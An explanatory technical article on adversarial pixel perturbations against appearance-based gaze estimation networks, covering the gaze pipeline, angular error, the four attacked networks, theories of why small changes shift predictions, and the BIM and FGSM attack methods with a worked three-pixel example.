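# Adversarial attacks on appearance-based gaze estimation networks

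## What does a gaze estimation network compute, and what counts as an attack on it?

Appearance-based gaze estimation determines where a person is looking from an ordinary picture of the face or eyes. A neural network, trained on many pictures with recorded gaze directions, maps the pixels directly to a direction in space. Applications include typing by eye, logging in to a device by gaze, steering a wheelchair and checking whether a driver is watching the road. As with other image networks, an attacker can make small, specially computed changes to the pixels that leave the picture looking much the same but cause the network to output a direction far from the true one. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, demonstrated this on four networks and believed they were the first to do so.

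Model-based trackers instead typically use an infrared light to put a small reflection on the cornea, a camera to locate that reflection and the pupil, and a geometric model of the eye to calculate the gaze direction. They can be very accurate, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Coarse-to-Fine Adaptive Network for Appearance-Based Gaze Estimation* that they often need dedicated hardware and a user within about 60 cm, while an appearance-based estimator needs only a webcam.

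### From a webcam frame to two angles

Zhang, Sugano and colleagues (2017), in *MPIIGaze*, describe steps that are still the usual starting point. A detector first finds the face in the frame. In their own data it found no face in about 5% of images, which they discarded. A second program marks the four eye corners and two mouth corners as landmarks. Fitting a generic 3D face model to these landmarks gives the head's position and rotation relative to the camera.

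Normalisation comes next. A head can shift along three axes and turn about three more, and every one of these movements changes how the eye looks in the picture. To spare the network most of that variation, the software warps the picture into what an imaginary second camera would have recorded, a camera that points straight at the eye, is level with the head and sits at a fixed distance (600 mm in this set-up). The warp is

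$$W = C_n M C_r^{-1}, \qquad M = SR,$$

where $C_r$ describes the optics of the real camera, $C_n$ those of the imaginary one, $R$ is the rotation and $S$ the scaling. If the eye region were flat, this would remove four of the six degrees of freedom. The software then cuts out a patch of 60 × 36 pixels around the eye, converts it to greyscale and evens out its brightness.

The network takes this patch and the remaining two head angles as input and outputs the gaze direction as two numbers, pitch (up or down) and yaw (left or right). The software rotates that direction back into the real camera's coordinates and, if the screen's position is available, extends the line until it meets the screen. Newer systems sometimes use a simpler method. *MultiNet* (Ligostaev, Conci and colleagues, 2026), for example, skips the imaginary camera and only scales, rotates and shifts the picture around the detected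 eyes.

Mistakes early in the chain affect the final gaze estimate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the automatic landmarks with hand-corrected ones, the mean error on a dataset the network had not trained on fell from 10.8° to 9.8°. The pixel attacks of Xu and colleagues, however, alter the finished crop, the array of numbers that goes into the network, so the alteration never passes through a lens, a face detector or the warp.

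### The angle between two gaze directions

Pitch $\theta$ and yaw $\phi$ together fix a three-dimensional vector of length one. In the convention that Ligostaev and colleagues use, it is

$$\mathbf{g} = (-\cos\theta\sin\phi,\; -\sin\theta,\; -\cos\theta\cos\phi).$$

The minus signs come from the camera's axes, the third of which points out into the scene. Someone looking straight into the lens has zero pitch, zero yaw and $\mathbf{g} = (0, 0, -1)$. From here on, "straight ahead" means this direction.

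The angular error between two directions $\mathbf{g}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{g}}$ is the angle between their vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{g}, \hat{\mathbf{g}}) = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{g}}}{\|\mathbf{g}\|\,\|\hat{\mathbf{g}}\|}\right).$$

(A reader who checks this against the widely used review *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning* (2021) will find the arccosine missing there. Without it the formula gives a cosine and not an angle.)

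The formula matters because pitch and yaw do not simply add. Xu and colleagues tried to push predictions towards four targets, each 45° up or down and 45° left or right. The cosine is the same for 45° and −45°, so the dot product of each target vector with the straight-ahead vector is cos 45° × cos 45° = 0.5. The angle whose cosine is 0.5 is 60°, so all four targets are 60° from straight ahead.

People at a laptop rarely look exactly into the lens, because the camera usually sits above the screen. For a person looking 10° below the lens, the two upper targets are about 68° away and the two lower ones about 52°. The average over the four stays close to 60°, so an estimator that is not under attack will show an average error of roughly 60° to these targets.

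At a viewing distance of 60 cm, a 60° change in gaze direction moves the point of gaze by more than a metre, well off any laptop screen, while a 5° change moves it by about 5 cm.

### The data and the four networks

Four datasets recur in the attack experiments. MPIIGaze, from Zhang and colleagues, contains 213,659 images of 15 people, taken on their own laptops over periods of nine days to three months. Every ten minutes, a program asked them to look at 20 dots on the screen and confirm each with a key press. The true gaze directions range about 18° to either side, and from 1.5° above the horizontal to 20° below it. The furthest is only some 27° from straight ahead, so a network trained on this dataset gets no examples of the 45° target directions. MPIIFaceGaze contains roughly 45,000 whole-face images of the same 15 people.

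EYEDIAP consists of 94 laboratory video clips of 16 people following a dot on a screen or a floating ball, with little variation in lighting. RT-GENE is the name of both a dataset and a network. For the dataset, Fischer, Chang and Demiris (2018), in *RT-GENE*, recorded 15 people moving freely between 0.5 and 2.9 m from the camera. Eye-tracking glasses measured their gaze direction for the labels, and an image-generating network then removed the glasses from the images. The 122,531 labelled images are harder than the laptop data because a face covers only about 100 × 100 pixels on average, compared with 485 × 485 in MPIIGaze, and the labels are off by about 2.6°.

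The four networks that Xu and colleagues attacked differ mostly in their inputs. *It's Written All Over Your Face* (Zhang, Sugano and colleagues, 2016) introduced Full-Face, which takes one large face image and learns a map of weights that strengthens or suppresses different regions of the face. Gaze-Net, from the *MPIIGaze* paper, uses a single eye. The RT-GENE network uses both eyes; the attacked copy had a smaller backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) to save computation. CA-Net, by Cheng and colleagues, computes a rough direction from the face and adds a correction computed from the two eyes. The clean errors below (errors on unaltered images) come from the benchmark in *Appearance-based Gaze Estimation With Deep Learning*, which ran the same tests on all four networks.

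| Network | Input image | Clean error, MPIIFaceGaze | Clean error, EYEDIAP | Dataset in the 2021 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | one face, 448 × 448 | 4.93° | 6.53° | MPIIFaceGaze |
| Gaze-Net | one greyscale eye, 60 × 36 | 5.76° | 6.79° | MPIIGaze |
| RT-GENE | two greyscale eyes (Xu and colleagues give no size) | 4.66° | 6.02° | RT-GENE |
| CA-Net | one colour face, 224 × 224, and two greyscale eyes, 60 × 36 | 4.27° | 5.27° | MPIIFaceGaze and EYEDIAP |

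Full-Face has 200,704 input pixels and Gaze-Net has 2,160, so an attacker on Full-Face has about 93 times as many pixels to alter.

### How large is an ordinary error?

Estimators have improved less since 2021 than one might expect. In October 2026 Ligostaev and colleagues published a comparison of nine systems they had trained themselves, seven established designs and two of their own. When tested on people in MPIIFaceGaze who were absent from the training data, the systems had mean errors of 2.5° to 4.6°. Full-Face, a ten-year-old design, had a mean error of 3.8°. The range was 7.5° to 9.4° on Gaze360, which has 238 people indoors and outdoors in a wide range of head poses, and 7.6° to 14° on a new set of office recordings. The setting in which people are recorded still affects the error more than the choice of network does.

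Calibrating to one user greatly reduces error. *GazeShift*, a 2026 method that learns without gaze labels, has an error of 7.15° on MPIIGaze without personal calibration. Its error is 1.84° with calibration on infrared close-ups from inside a virtual-reality headset, though an unknown part of that difference comes from the change of camera. The lighter of the two MultiNet models missed the point of gaze by about 13.5 mm, or roughly 1°, in a person-specific test at 80 cm from the screen.

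The copies Xu and colleagues trained varied in accuracy. Their clean errors appear to have been 2.5° for Full-Face and 4.6° for Gaze-Net, each tested on a single held-out person, and 10.2° for RT-GENE, tested on its own, harder dataset. An attack that adds 10° would therefore triple Gaze-Net's error but double RT-GENE's.

### Defining the attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input image, computed to make the network's output wrong. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel of value 100 can take any value from 92 to 108. Mathematicians call this an L∞ bound because it limits only the largest single change. Any number of pixels may change, and usually nearly all of them do.

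ε is a rough stand-in for visibility. Xu and colleagues tested values from 1 to 64, and 64 is a quarter of the whole scale, which sounds blatant. Yet they noticed that some images made under that ceiling looked hardly altered, because the attack had moved in very small steps. (The size of one step is the step size, α.) Other images at the same ε carried plainly visible noise.

In a targeted attack the attacker picks a direction $\mathbf{t}$ and looks for an altered image $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ that brings the output of the network $\mathcal{G}$ as close to it as possible:

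$$\min_{\tilde{\mathbf{x}}}\; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}), \mathbf{t}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad \tilde{\mathbf{x}} \in [0, 255]^n.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original image and $n$ is the number of pixel values. An untargeted attack maximises the angular error relative to the true direction under the same constraints, without aiming for a particular direction. The 2021 experiments all used targeted attacks.

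Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if each pixel changed slightly. A black-box attacker, without the weights, can at most submit images and see the predicted angles. The attacker's access depends a good deal on how the developer obtained the estimator. Du (2026), in the TU Delft doctoral thesis *Efficient and trustworthy gaze estimation*, distinguishes training one's own model, adopting a pre-trained one and calling a cloud service. Anyone can get white-box access to a pre-trained model that is publicly downloadable, while a cloud service that returns only gaze directions limits people outside the provider to black-box access.

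Du addresses a different threat to pre-trained models, the backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and later activates with a visual trigger. Adversarial perturbations work on networks trained without such tampering. So do adversarial patches, which are visible regions of optimised pixels that replace part of an image and work across many images. Unlike perturbations, patches can change pixels by more than the bound ε.

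### Success without a class boundary

Most research on adversarial attacks concerns classifiers, networks that sort images into categories. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the predicted category, for example from "cat" to "dog". A gaze estimator performs regression, so its output varies continuously and there is no class boundary to cross. Almost any change to the pixels moves the predicted direction by some amount, if only a hundredth of a degree. The result of an attack is therefore a distance, and a person has to decide how large it must be to count as a failure of the network.

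Xu and colleagues set no such threshold. They report the error to the attacker's target, which is small when a network is vulnerable, and the error to the true direction, which is large when it is vulnerable. Both are easy to misread without knowing how far the target was from the true direction. Suppose that an attack leaves the prediction 40° from the target. The attack has missed the target, but the prediction began about 60° away, so it must have moved by at least 20°, several times the ordinary error of these networks. If a targeted attack succeeds completely, its error to the true direction equals the distance from that direction to the target, around 60° here. That figure reflects where the attacker put the target, and a more distant target would have allowed a larger error.

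The clean error could serve as a minimum threshold for a successful attack, because a shift of 2° is smaller than the 3° to 5° error that a good estimator makes anyway. For MPIIGaze, a stricter threshold could be 13.9°, the error Zhang and colleagues report for a predictor that ignores the image and always outputs the average gaze direction of the training data. If an attack pushes the network's error relative to the true gaze direction above that, the network is less accurate than a constant prediction.

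In deployed systems, how much error counts as a successful attack will usually depend on the application. Ligostaev and colleagues mention one design that divides the screen into 21 fixed areas and outputs only the area, which turns the problem back into classification, with boundaries between the areas. For someone typing by eye, a shift of 3 cm may select the wrong key. A driver monitor that only has to distinguish the road from the dashboard could tolerate larger shifts, except when a prediction is near the dividing line, where a small shift could change the output.

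## Why can changes too small to see turn the predicted gaze?

A gaze estimator takes in thousands or hundreds of thousands of pixel values and returns two angles. Each value has only a tiny effect on those angles, but an attacker who knows the direction of each effect can change the pixels so that the effects add up. With random noise, the effects mostly cancel out. It is less clear why training leaves networks so sensitive to these combined changes, and researchers have offered at least three explanations.

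### Adding up small influences

Let $y$ be one of the two predicted angles, say yaw, and let the attacker change pixel value $x_i$ by $\delta_i$. For small changes, a first-order (straight-line) approximation gives the shift in the angle:

$$\Delta y \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i .$$

The derivative $\partial y/\partial x_i$ is the sensitivity of the predicted angle to the pixel value $x_i$, in degrees per grey level. Some sensitivities are positive and others negative. Suppose that brightening one pixel turns the predicted gaze slightly left and brightening its neighbour turns it equally far right. Brightening both then leaves the gaze unchanged, while brightening one and darkening the other turns it twice as far as changing one pixel alone.

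Under the perturbation bound ε, no term in the sum can contribute more than $\varepsilon\,|\partial y/\partial x_i|$. The attacker reaches that maximum in every term at once by moving each value the full distance ε, up where the sensitivity is positive and down where it is negative:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right), \qquad \max|\Delta y| \approx \varepsilon S, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

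$S$ is the total sensitivity, the number of degrees the angle turns if every value moves one grey level in the worst direction. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives the general version of this result, which also covers bounds other than L∞. For a targeted attack, the angular error to the target replaces $y$ and the sign flips, because the attacker wants that error to fall. By the same reasoning, reducing an error of $\mathcal{L}$ degrees to zero requires an ε of at least $\mathcal{L}/S$. If $S$ is 10° per grey level and the target is 60° away, ε has to be at least 6.

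A colour image of 448 × 448 pixels has 602,112 values. To turn the prediction by 40° at ε = 4, the attacker needs an average sensitivity of

$$\frac{40^\circ}{4 \times 602{,}112} \approx 0.0000166^\circ \text{ per grey level.}$$

For a user 60 cm from the screen, a turn that small moves the point of gaze by about 0.0002 mm, too little for anyone testing one pixel at a time to notice.

Suppose each value still moves by 4 levels, but up or down at random instead of in the direction the attacker chooses. If all the sensitivities are equal in size, the typical (root-mean-square) shift is $\varepsilon S/\sqrt{n}$, which is 40°/776, or about 0.05°. The attack changes every value by the same amount, but its shift is 776 times as large. Random noise would need an ε of about 3,100 to match it, on a scale that ends at 255.

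The network outputs only two angles, so all but two of the 602,112 independent ways to change the image leave both angles unchanged, to first order. A random change consists almost entirely of these harmless changes.

The ratio between attack and noise is largest when the network is equally sensitive to every pixel value. If only 5% of the values matter, perhaps those around the eyes, and they matter equally, the ratio drops from 776 to about 174, and noise of the same strength causes a typical shift of 0.23°. The square of the ratio gives a rough count of how many pixel values take part in an attack, so the ratio is worth measuring on a real network.

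An untargeted attacker has the extra problem of choosing which way to push. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, formulate this as making the output vector move as far as possible:

$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\; \|\mathbf{J}\boldsymbol\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\boldsymbol\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf{J}$ is the table of all sensitivities, with one row per output. With many outputs, as when a network colours in a whole photograph, this can be a hard search problem. With two angles it is easy, because the attacker can try a few dozen directions around the circle, work out the best signs for each and keep the largest shift.

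### How far does the straight line hold?

The calculation treats the sensitivities as fixed while the image changes. For a network with $L$ layers, Balda and colleagues write them as a product,

$$\mathbf{J} = \mathbf{D}_L\mathbf{W}_L \cdots \mathbf{D}_2\mathbf{W}_2\,\mathbf{D}_1\mathbf{W}_1 ,$$

in which each $\mathbf{W}$ holds a layer's weights and each $\mathbf{D}$ the slopes of its activation functions. In networks with rectified linear units, which pass positive signals and block negative ones, every slope is 1 or 0. A perturbation that pushes enough units across zero changes the $\mathbf{D}$ matrices, and the signs that were best for the original image may be wrong for the altered one.

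The step-size results from Xu and colleagues allow a rough check. With ε = 1 and steps of 2 or 4 grey levels, a single step clipped to the bound moves every value exactly one level above or below the original, except values already at the end of the scale, which is the first-order solution. The attack ran four such steps and kept the best image. On Full-Face, the prediction ended 45.0° from the target, about 15° closer than its starting distance of roughly 60°. Under the same bound, steps of an eighth of a level, with the gradient recomputed each time, brought it to 33.8° from the target, about 26° closer than at the start.

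If Full-Face were linear over that range, small steps would have gained almost nothing. The geometry of angles may explain some of the gap, since the best direction of approach changes slightly along the way, but 11° is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Full-Face's sensitivities seem to change noticeably within one grey level.

Gaze-Net, which takes a single small eye image as input, is much closer to linear. At ε = 1 the large and small steps end within 0.2° of each other. Raising ε from 1 to 2 brings the prediction 2.9° closer to the target. The gain falls to 2.3° per grey level between 4 and 8, and to 1.7° between 8 and 16. The average prediction is still 27° short of the target at ε = 16, so the gain does not shrink simply because predictions have reached it.

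Saturation probably plays a part. A unit that has switched off no longer transmits changes, and a dark pupil pixel with a value of 10 can fall by only 10 levels however large ε is. At ε = 64, the largest bound Xu and colleagues tried, the product $\varepsilon S$ for Gaze-Net would exceed 180°, the largest possible angle between two directions.

The first-order term can also vanish. Balda and colleagues mention perturbations that have no first-order effect and act only through curvature, so the attacker needs a quadratic or higher approximation. Similarly, when an estimator's prediction is exactly right, its squared error is at a minimum and the gradient of that error is zero. The gradient's signs then give an untargeted attack no direction until something moves the prediction away from the correct value.

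### What must an accurate estimator notice?

High sensitivity looks unavoidable in gaze estimation because the pupil moves very little in the image when the eye turns. If the eyeball is a sphere with a radius of about 12 mm, one degree of rotation moves the pupil about 0.2 mm sideways. At a distance of 60 cm, a webcam with a 60° field of view and 1,280 pixels across covers a width of 693 mm, or 1.85 pixels per millimetre, so the pupil moves about 0.4 pixel in the image.

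An estimator that is accurate to a few degrees has to respond to shifts of one or two pixels in the position of the iris, while ignoring much larger differences in skin, lighting and background. So it must react strongly to small changes near the eye, and attackers plausibly exploit this sensitivity. But no gaze experiment has established it as a cause, and judging by the numbers, it probably cannot be the whole cause.

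A shift of 0.4 pixel can change grey levels substantially. Suppose the white of the eye is 80 levels brighter than the iris. When a sharp edge between them moves by 0.4 pixel, the values along that edge change by about 32 levels. A network can then register the one degree of real rotation that causes this shift with a total sensitivity of only 1/32, or about 0.03° per grey level. An attacker limited to ε = 4 could then imitate a rotation of 0.125°. In a blurred image, the change spreads over more pixels and each one changes less, perhaps by 10 levels, so the same attacker could imitate 0.4°.

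The measured networks are far more sensitive than this minimum. Gaze-Net moved 2.9° per grey level and Full-Face about 26°. If their crops have roughly the scale of the webcam picture, that is 30 to 90 times the minimum for Gaze-Net and 260 to 830 times for Full-Face. The minimum depends on assumed values for contrast and blur, and a network that must also cope with moving heads and changing light will need more sensitivity, but these points don't fully explain a factor in the hundreds. Most of the sensitivity that an attack on Full-Face exploits appears to be unnecessary for reading the position of the iris.

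### Where does the surplus come from?

One explanation is that the networks have so many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so many tiny effects add up, as in the sum above. Balda and colleagues report that another paper challenged this linearity hypothesis two years later. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2018) state the claim about input size in the title of their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases With Input Dimension*.

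Engineers usually choose a network's starting weights so that its signals stay about the same size however many inputs there are. For $n$ inputs with random signs, this makes each weight roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The attacker's sum has $n$ terms of that size, all with the same sign, so it grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. By this rule, Full-Face should be about 17 times as sensitive as Gaze-Net. The figures above give about 9, but the two networks differ in so many other ways that the rough agreement may be a coincidence.

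However, a large number of pixels does not by itself make $S$ large. Suppose someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four, and the network averages each block. Each sensitivity falls to a quarter, but there are four times as many, so $S$ stays the same. Extra pixels help the attacker only if training doesn't reduce each pixel's influence enough to offset their number. Accumulation explains how small sensitivities can add up to a large $S$, but not why $S$ is large.

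Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, start from that question and do so for regression, where there is less theory than for classification. They propose that training settles on numerically unstable functions, a term from computing for functions whose output changes a great deal when the input changes slightly. A stable function has a constant $K$ such that

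$$|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol\delta)| \le K\,\|\boldsymbol\delta\|,$$

and an attacker of strength ε can then shift the output by no more than $K\varepsilon$. The product of layers shows one way in which instability could arise. If each of 16 layers magnified a change by a modest factor of 1.5, the whole network would magnify it more than 600 times.

A small perturbation should not change a classifier's output, but a regression network's output has to vary with its input, because a network that always gives the same answer is stable but useless. During training, Nguyen and Raff therefore sample random points near each example and penalise a change in the prediction only when it exceeds the difference between the example's label and that of its nearest neighbour in the data. For gaze estimation, this would allow the sensitivity needed to follow real eye rotations and penalise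 anything beyond it.

The penalty was tested on six regression tasks with tables of numbers as inputs, including predicting house prices, the position of a slice in a CT scan and the wear of a ship's turbine. On house prices, it cut the mean squared error under a ten-step attack from 48.9 to 25.0 and left the error on unaltered data almost unchanged. On the CT task, the error under attack fell from 522 to 321, but the error on unaltered data rose from 94 to 145. The penalty gave the lowest error under attack on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, predicting how dangerous a program is, a plain penalty on the gradient did better.

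Nguyen and Raff also checked whether attacks were stronger where the true value is large or where training examples are sparse, but neither pattern held across the datasets. They conclude that instability is the best current explanation for why their penalty works.

That is reasonable for their networks, which had a single hidden layer and at most 482 inputs, but it is harder to apply to gaze. On five of the six tasks, the damage from one large step was within 2% of the damage from ten small ones, so these functions were almost linear within the bound, unlike Full-Face. The random sampling is also a problem, because random noise is up to 22 times weaker than a worst-case perturbation with 482 inputs and up to 776 times weaker with 602,112. A penalty that samples at random would therefore capture little of what an attacker can do to a face image, and Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their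 samples may miss the region where adversarial examples lie.

Instability is also a somewhat circular explanation, because calling a function unstable comes close to restating that small changes in its input move its output a long way. The idea has been useful mainly as a guide to training. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression*, cite it to support a training objective that encourages similar predictions for similar inputs.

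In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue that images contain patterns that predict the right answer but are too faint or too strange for people to use. Training rewards accuracy, so networks learn these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker can change the faint ones without altering anything a person would notice. Their main evidence comes from classifiers. They altered images so that a network mistook them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class and trained a new network on them. The new network classified unaltered images with useful accuracy, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

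Gaze data could contain something similar. Looking down lowers the eyelid, which slightly changes the shading of skin well away from the iris. A laptop screen leaves a reflection on the eye whose position relative to the pupil depends on where the person is looking. A network might pick up traces of these effects that are too faint for a person to see. If so, part of the surplus sensitivity is useful, and removing it would reduce accuracy. Better training could remove pure instability without that loss. Both may be present, since a network may use faint cues and magnify them far too much.

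No one has directly tested any of the three explanations on a gaze network. Xu and colleagues offer only attention maps, which use colour to mark the parts of the face that most affect the output. They report that the marked areas change after an attack. This describes what an attack does inside Full-Face but doesn't explain why such a small change can do it. Feng's (2023) TU Delft bachelor thesis, *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation*, sets out to measure the effects of attacks and adversarial training, and does not examine why the attacks work.

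### Gaze hidden in an average face

The closest thing to evidence about invisible gaze cues comes from *PrivateGaze* (Du, Jia and colleagues, 2024), a system designed to let people use a commercial gaze service without sending it their faces. The software extracts gaze information from the real photo and writes it into an average face, a blend of pictures of many people. The service receives only this disguised image. The disguised images look nearly alike, and a network trained to identify the 15 people in MPIIFaceGaze from them was right 6.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

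Networks can still estimate gaze from the disguised faces. Du and colleagues trained the software on smartphone pictures, using their own gaze network as a surrogate, then tested the disguised faces on separate estimators trained on ordinary photos from a different dataset. Across five network designs, the mean error from the true gaze direction was 7.35° on disguised MPIIFaceGaze images and 7.62° on the originals. On another dataset, ColumbiaGaze, the disguise raised the error slightly, from 10.3° to 11.3°. To show what the software had added, they subtracted the average face and multiplied the difference by 30.

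Several independently trained networks can therefore estimate where someone is looking from a pattern that people can barely see, which fits the idea of Ilyas and colleagues well. The surrogate's error was even lower on the disguised faces than on real ones in validation (3.5° against 5.3°), possibly because the pattern added by the software indicates gaze more clearly than a natural face does.

The pattern added to the image sits in the eye region and may just be a very faint picture of an iris in the right place. A network that works on dim photographs would be able to estimate gaze from a low-contrast eye using only cues that people also use. Du and colleagues did not test whether people could judge the gaze direction from the magnified pattern.

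One of their comparisons suggests otherwise. Starting from the same average face, they computed an ordinary targeted perturbation that made the surrogate output the direction it had predicted for the real photo. If adversarial perturbations consisted of gaze cues that networks share, the other estimators should have recovered that direction from these images too. Their mean error on MPIIFaceGaze was 14.7°, about twice their error on the disguised faces. One of the five designs had a mean error of 10.0°, so some information may have transferred, but the perturbation seems to have mostly exploited quirks of the surrogate, which fits the instability account better.

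The disguise also depended partly on the service's output. Du and colleagues sent the service 500 ordinary photos and built the average face from those for which its output agreed with their surrogate's. With a randomly chosen average face, the error in one of the five designs rose from 7.2° to 9.1°.

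## How is the perturbation computed?

An attacker who has the network's weights can compute a perturbation with the same software that trained the network. In training, the software adjusts the weights to improve predictions on a fixed set of images. The attacker instead has it keep the weights fixed and adjust one image until the predicted gaze direction is close to the one the attacker wants.

### The targeted attack, step by step

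Xu and colleagues modified the basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced for image classifiers. It starts from the original image, $\mathbf{x}_0 = \mathbf{x}$, and repeats one update:

$$\mathbf{x}_k = \mathrm{Clip}_{\mathbf{x},\varepsilon}\Big\{\mathbf{x}_{k-1} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}_{k-1}), \mathbf{t})\big)\Big\}.$$

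1. The network predicts a gaze direction from the current image, and the software calculates the angular error $\mathcal{L}$ between this prediction and the target $\mathbf{t}$.
2. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in training, gives the rate at which that error would rise or fall if each pixel value increased.
3. Every pixel value moves by the step size α in whichever direction lowers the error.
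4. Clipping pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and any value below 0 or above 255 back to the end of the scale.

After $N$ iterations, the attack keeps the image with the smallest error to the target, which need not be the last one.

For a single pixel value $x$ that a step has moved to $x'$, Kurakin and colleagues write the clipping as

$$\min\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\}.$$

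The sign function discards the size of the gradient. A background pixel with a thousandth of the influence of an iris pixel moves just as far, so the noise spreads over the whole image. The choice of loss also matters less than one might expect. For vectors of length one, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sin\mathcal{L}}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x})).$$

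The factor $1/\sin\mathcal{L}$ is positive and the same for every pixel, so it changes no signs. An attack that maximised the cosine instead of minimising the angle would take exactly the same steps. (When the prediction hits the target exactly, the factor becomes a division by zero, and the code has to guard against it.)

### A network with three pixels

Take an imaginary network with three pixels that always outputs a pitch of zero and computes yaw as

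$$\text{yaw} = 0.4x_1 - 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 .$$

With zero pitch, the angular error is the difference in yaw. The original pixel values (100, 120, 80) give a yaw of 40 − 36 + 8 = 12°. The attacker wants 15° and uses α = 1 and ε = 2. Raising $x_1$ or $x_3$ increases the yaw and raising $x_2$ reduces it, so the attacker raises $x_1$ and $x_3$ and lowers $x_2$.

| Iteration | Pixel values after clipping | Yaw | Error to target |
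|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 120, 80 | 12.0° | 3.0° |
| 1 | 101, 119, 81 | 12.8° | 2.2° |
| 2 | 102, 118, 82 | 13.6° | 1.4° |
| 3 | 102, 118, 82 | 13.6° | 1.4° |

The third step would produce (103, 117, 83), but clipping returns all three values to their limits, so further iterations change nothing. The total sensitivity is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8° per grey level, so the attacker would need an ε of at least 3/0.8 = 3.75 to reach 15°.

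Smaller steps would not help here, because the network is linear and the bound stops the attack. They do help when the attack can reach the target within the bound. With a target of 12.5° and a step size of 1, the first step overshoots to 12.8°, the next returns to 12.0°, and the attack keeps alternating between the two. Keeping the best image leaves an error of 0.3°. With α = 0.125, each step turns the gaze by 0.1°, and the attack reaches 12.5° after five steps.

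### Step size and computing effort

Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, enough to carry a pixel value to its limit with a little to spare. Xu and colleagues wanted to compare many step sizes fairly and replaced this with

$$N = \left\lfloor \max\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}+4,\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)\right\rfloor .$$

For α = 0.125 and ε = 64, ε/α is 512, so the two candidates are 516 and 1,024 and the attack runs 1,024 iterations. Other settings need far fewer:

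| Step size α | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 32 |

Whenever ε is at least 4α, the steps add up to about 2ε grey levels, enough for a value to cross its whole permitted range once. The rule gives every such step size the same total reach, but smaller steps take much more computation. At ε = 64, an attack with α = 0.125 computes 32 times as many gradients as one with α = 4. Training Full-Face took 15 passes through about 42,000 images, or about 630,000 gradient computations. Attacking one person's 3,000 images with four targets at ε = 64 and α = 0.125 takes 12.3 million, about 20 times as many.

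The errors to the target generally fell as α shrank, which Xu and colleagues attribute to finer control and easier convergence. But smaller steps always came with more gradient computations in their experiment, so it cannot separate the two effects. The three-pixel network supports their explanation, because taking more large steps would not fix its overshoot. A real network is nonlinear, however, and another thousand large steps might find a better image by chance. Running α = 4 for 1,024 iterations would show whether the extra computations alone reduce the error.

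Feng's bachelor thesis, *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation*, reports the opposite trend, with the attack growing stronger as α rose from 0 to 1. Feng fixed the number of steps at ten, so an attack with α = 0.1 could move each value by only one grey level under a bound of five. The two results are compatible, but neither gives a best step size for gaze networks in general. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, found the same sensitivity to step size in attacks on classifiers. They drew the step size at random and got better results than standard attacks on two image datasets without extra computation.

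At ε = 64, small steps left the images nearly unaltered, which a rough calculation can explain. In principle, 1,024 steps of 0.125 could change a pixel value by 128 levels, but the gradient's sign keeps flipping as the prediction passes back and forth over the target. If the signs flipped at random, the typical net change would be √1024 × 0.125 = 4 levels. For 32 steps of size 4, it would be about 23 levels, a change that is easy to see in the image.

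Steps below one grey level produce fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so rounding erases any change smaller than half a level. For larger changes, the rounding errors behave like random noise and, given Full-Face's sensitivity, would shift its prediction by only about 0.01°.

### One step instead of many

With one iteration and α = ε, the attack becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The targeted version is

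$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}),\mathbf{t})\big),$$

again clipped to the pixel scale. On the three-pixel network with a target of 15°, it jumps straight to (102, 118, 82) and 13.6°, the same result as BIM for a single gradient computation. On a curved network, BIM has the advantage of recomputing the signs along the way.

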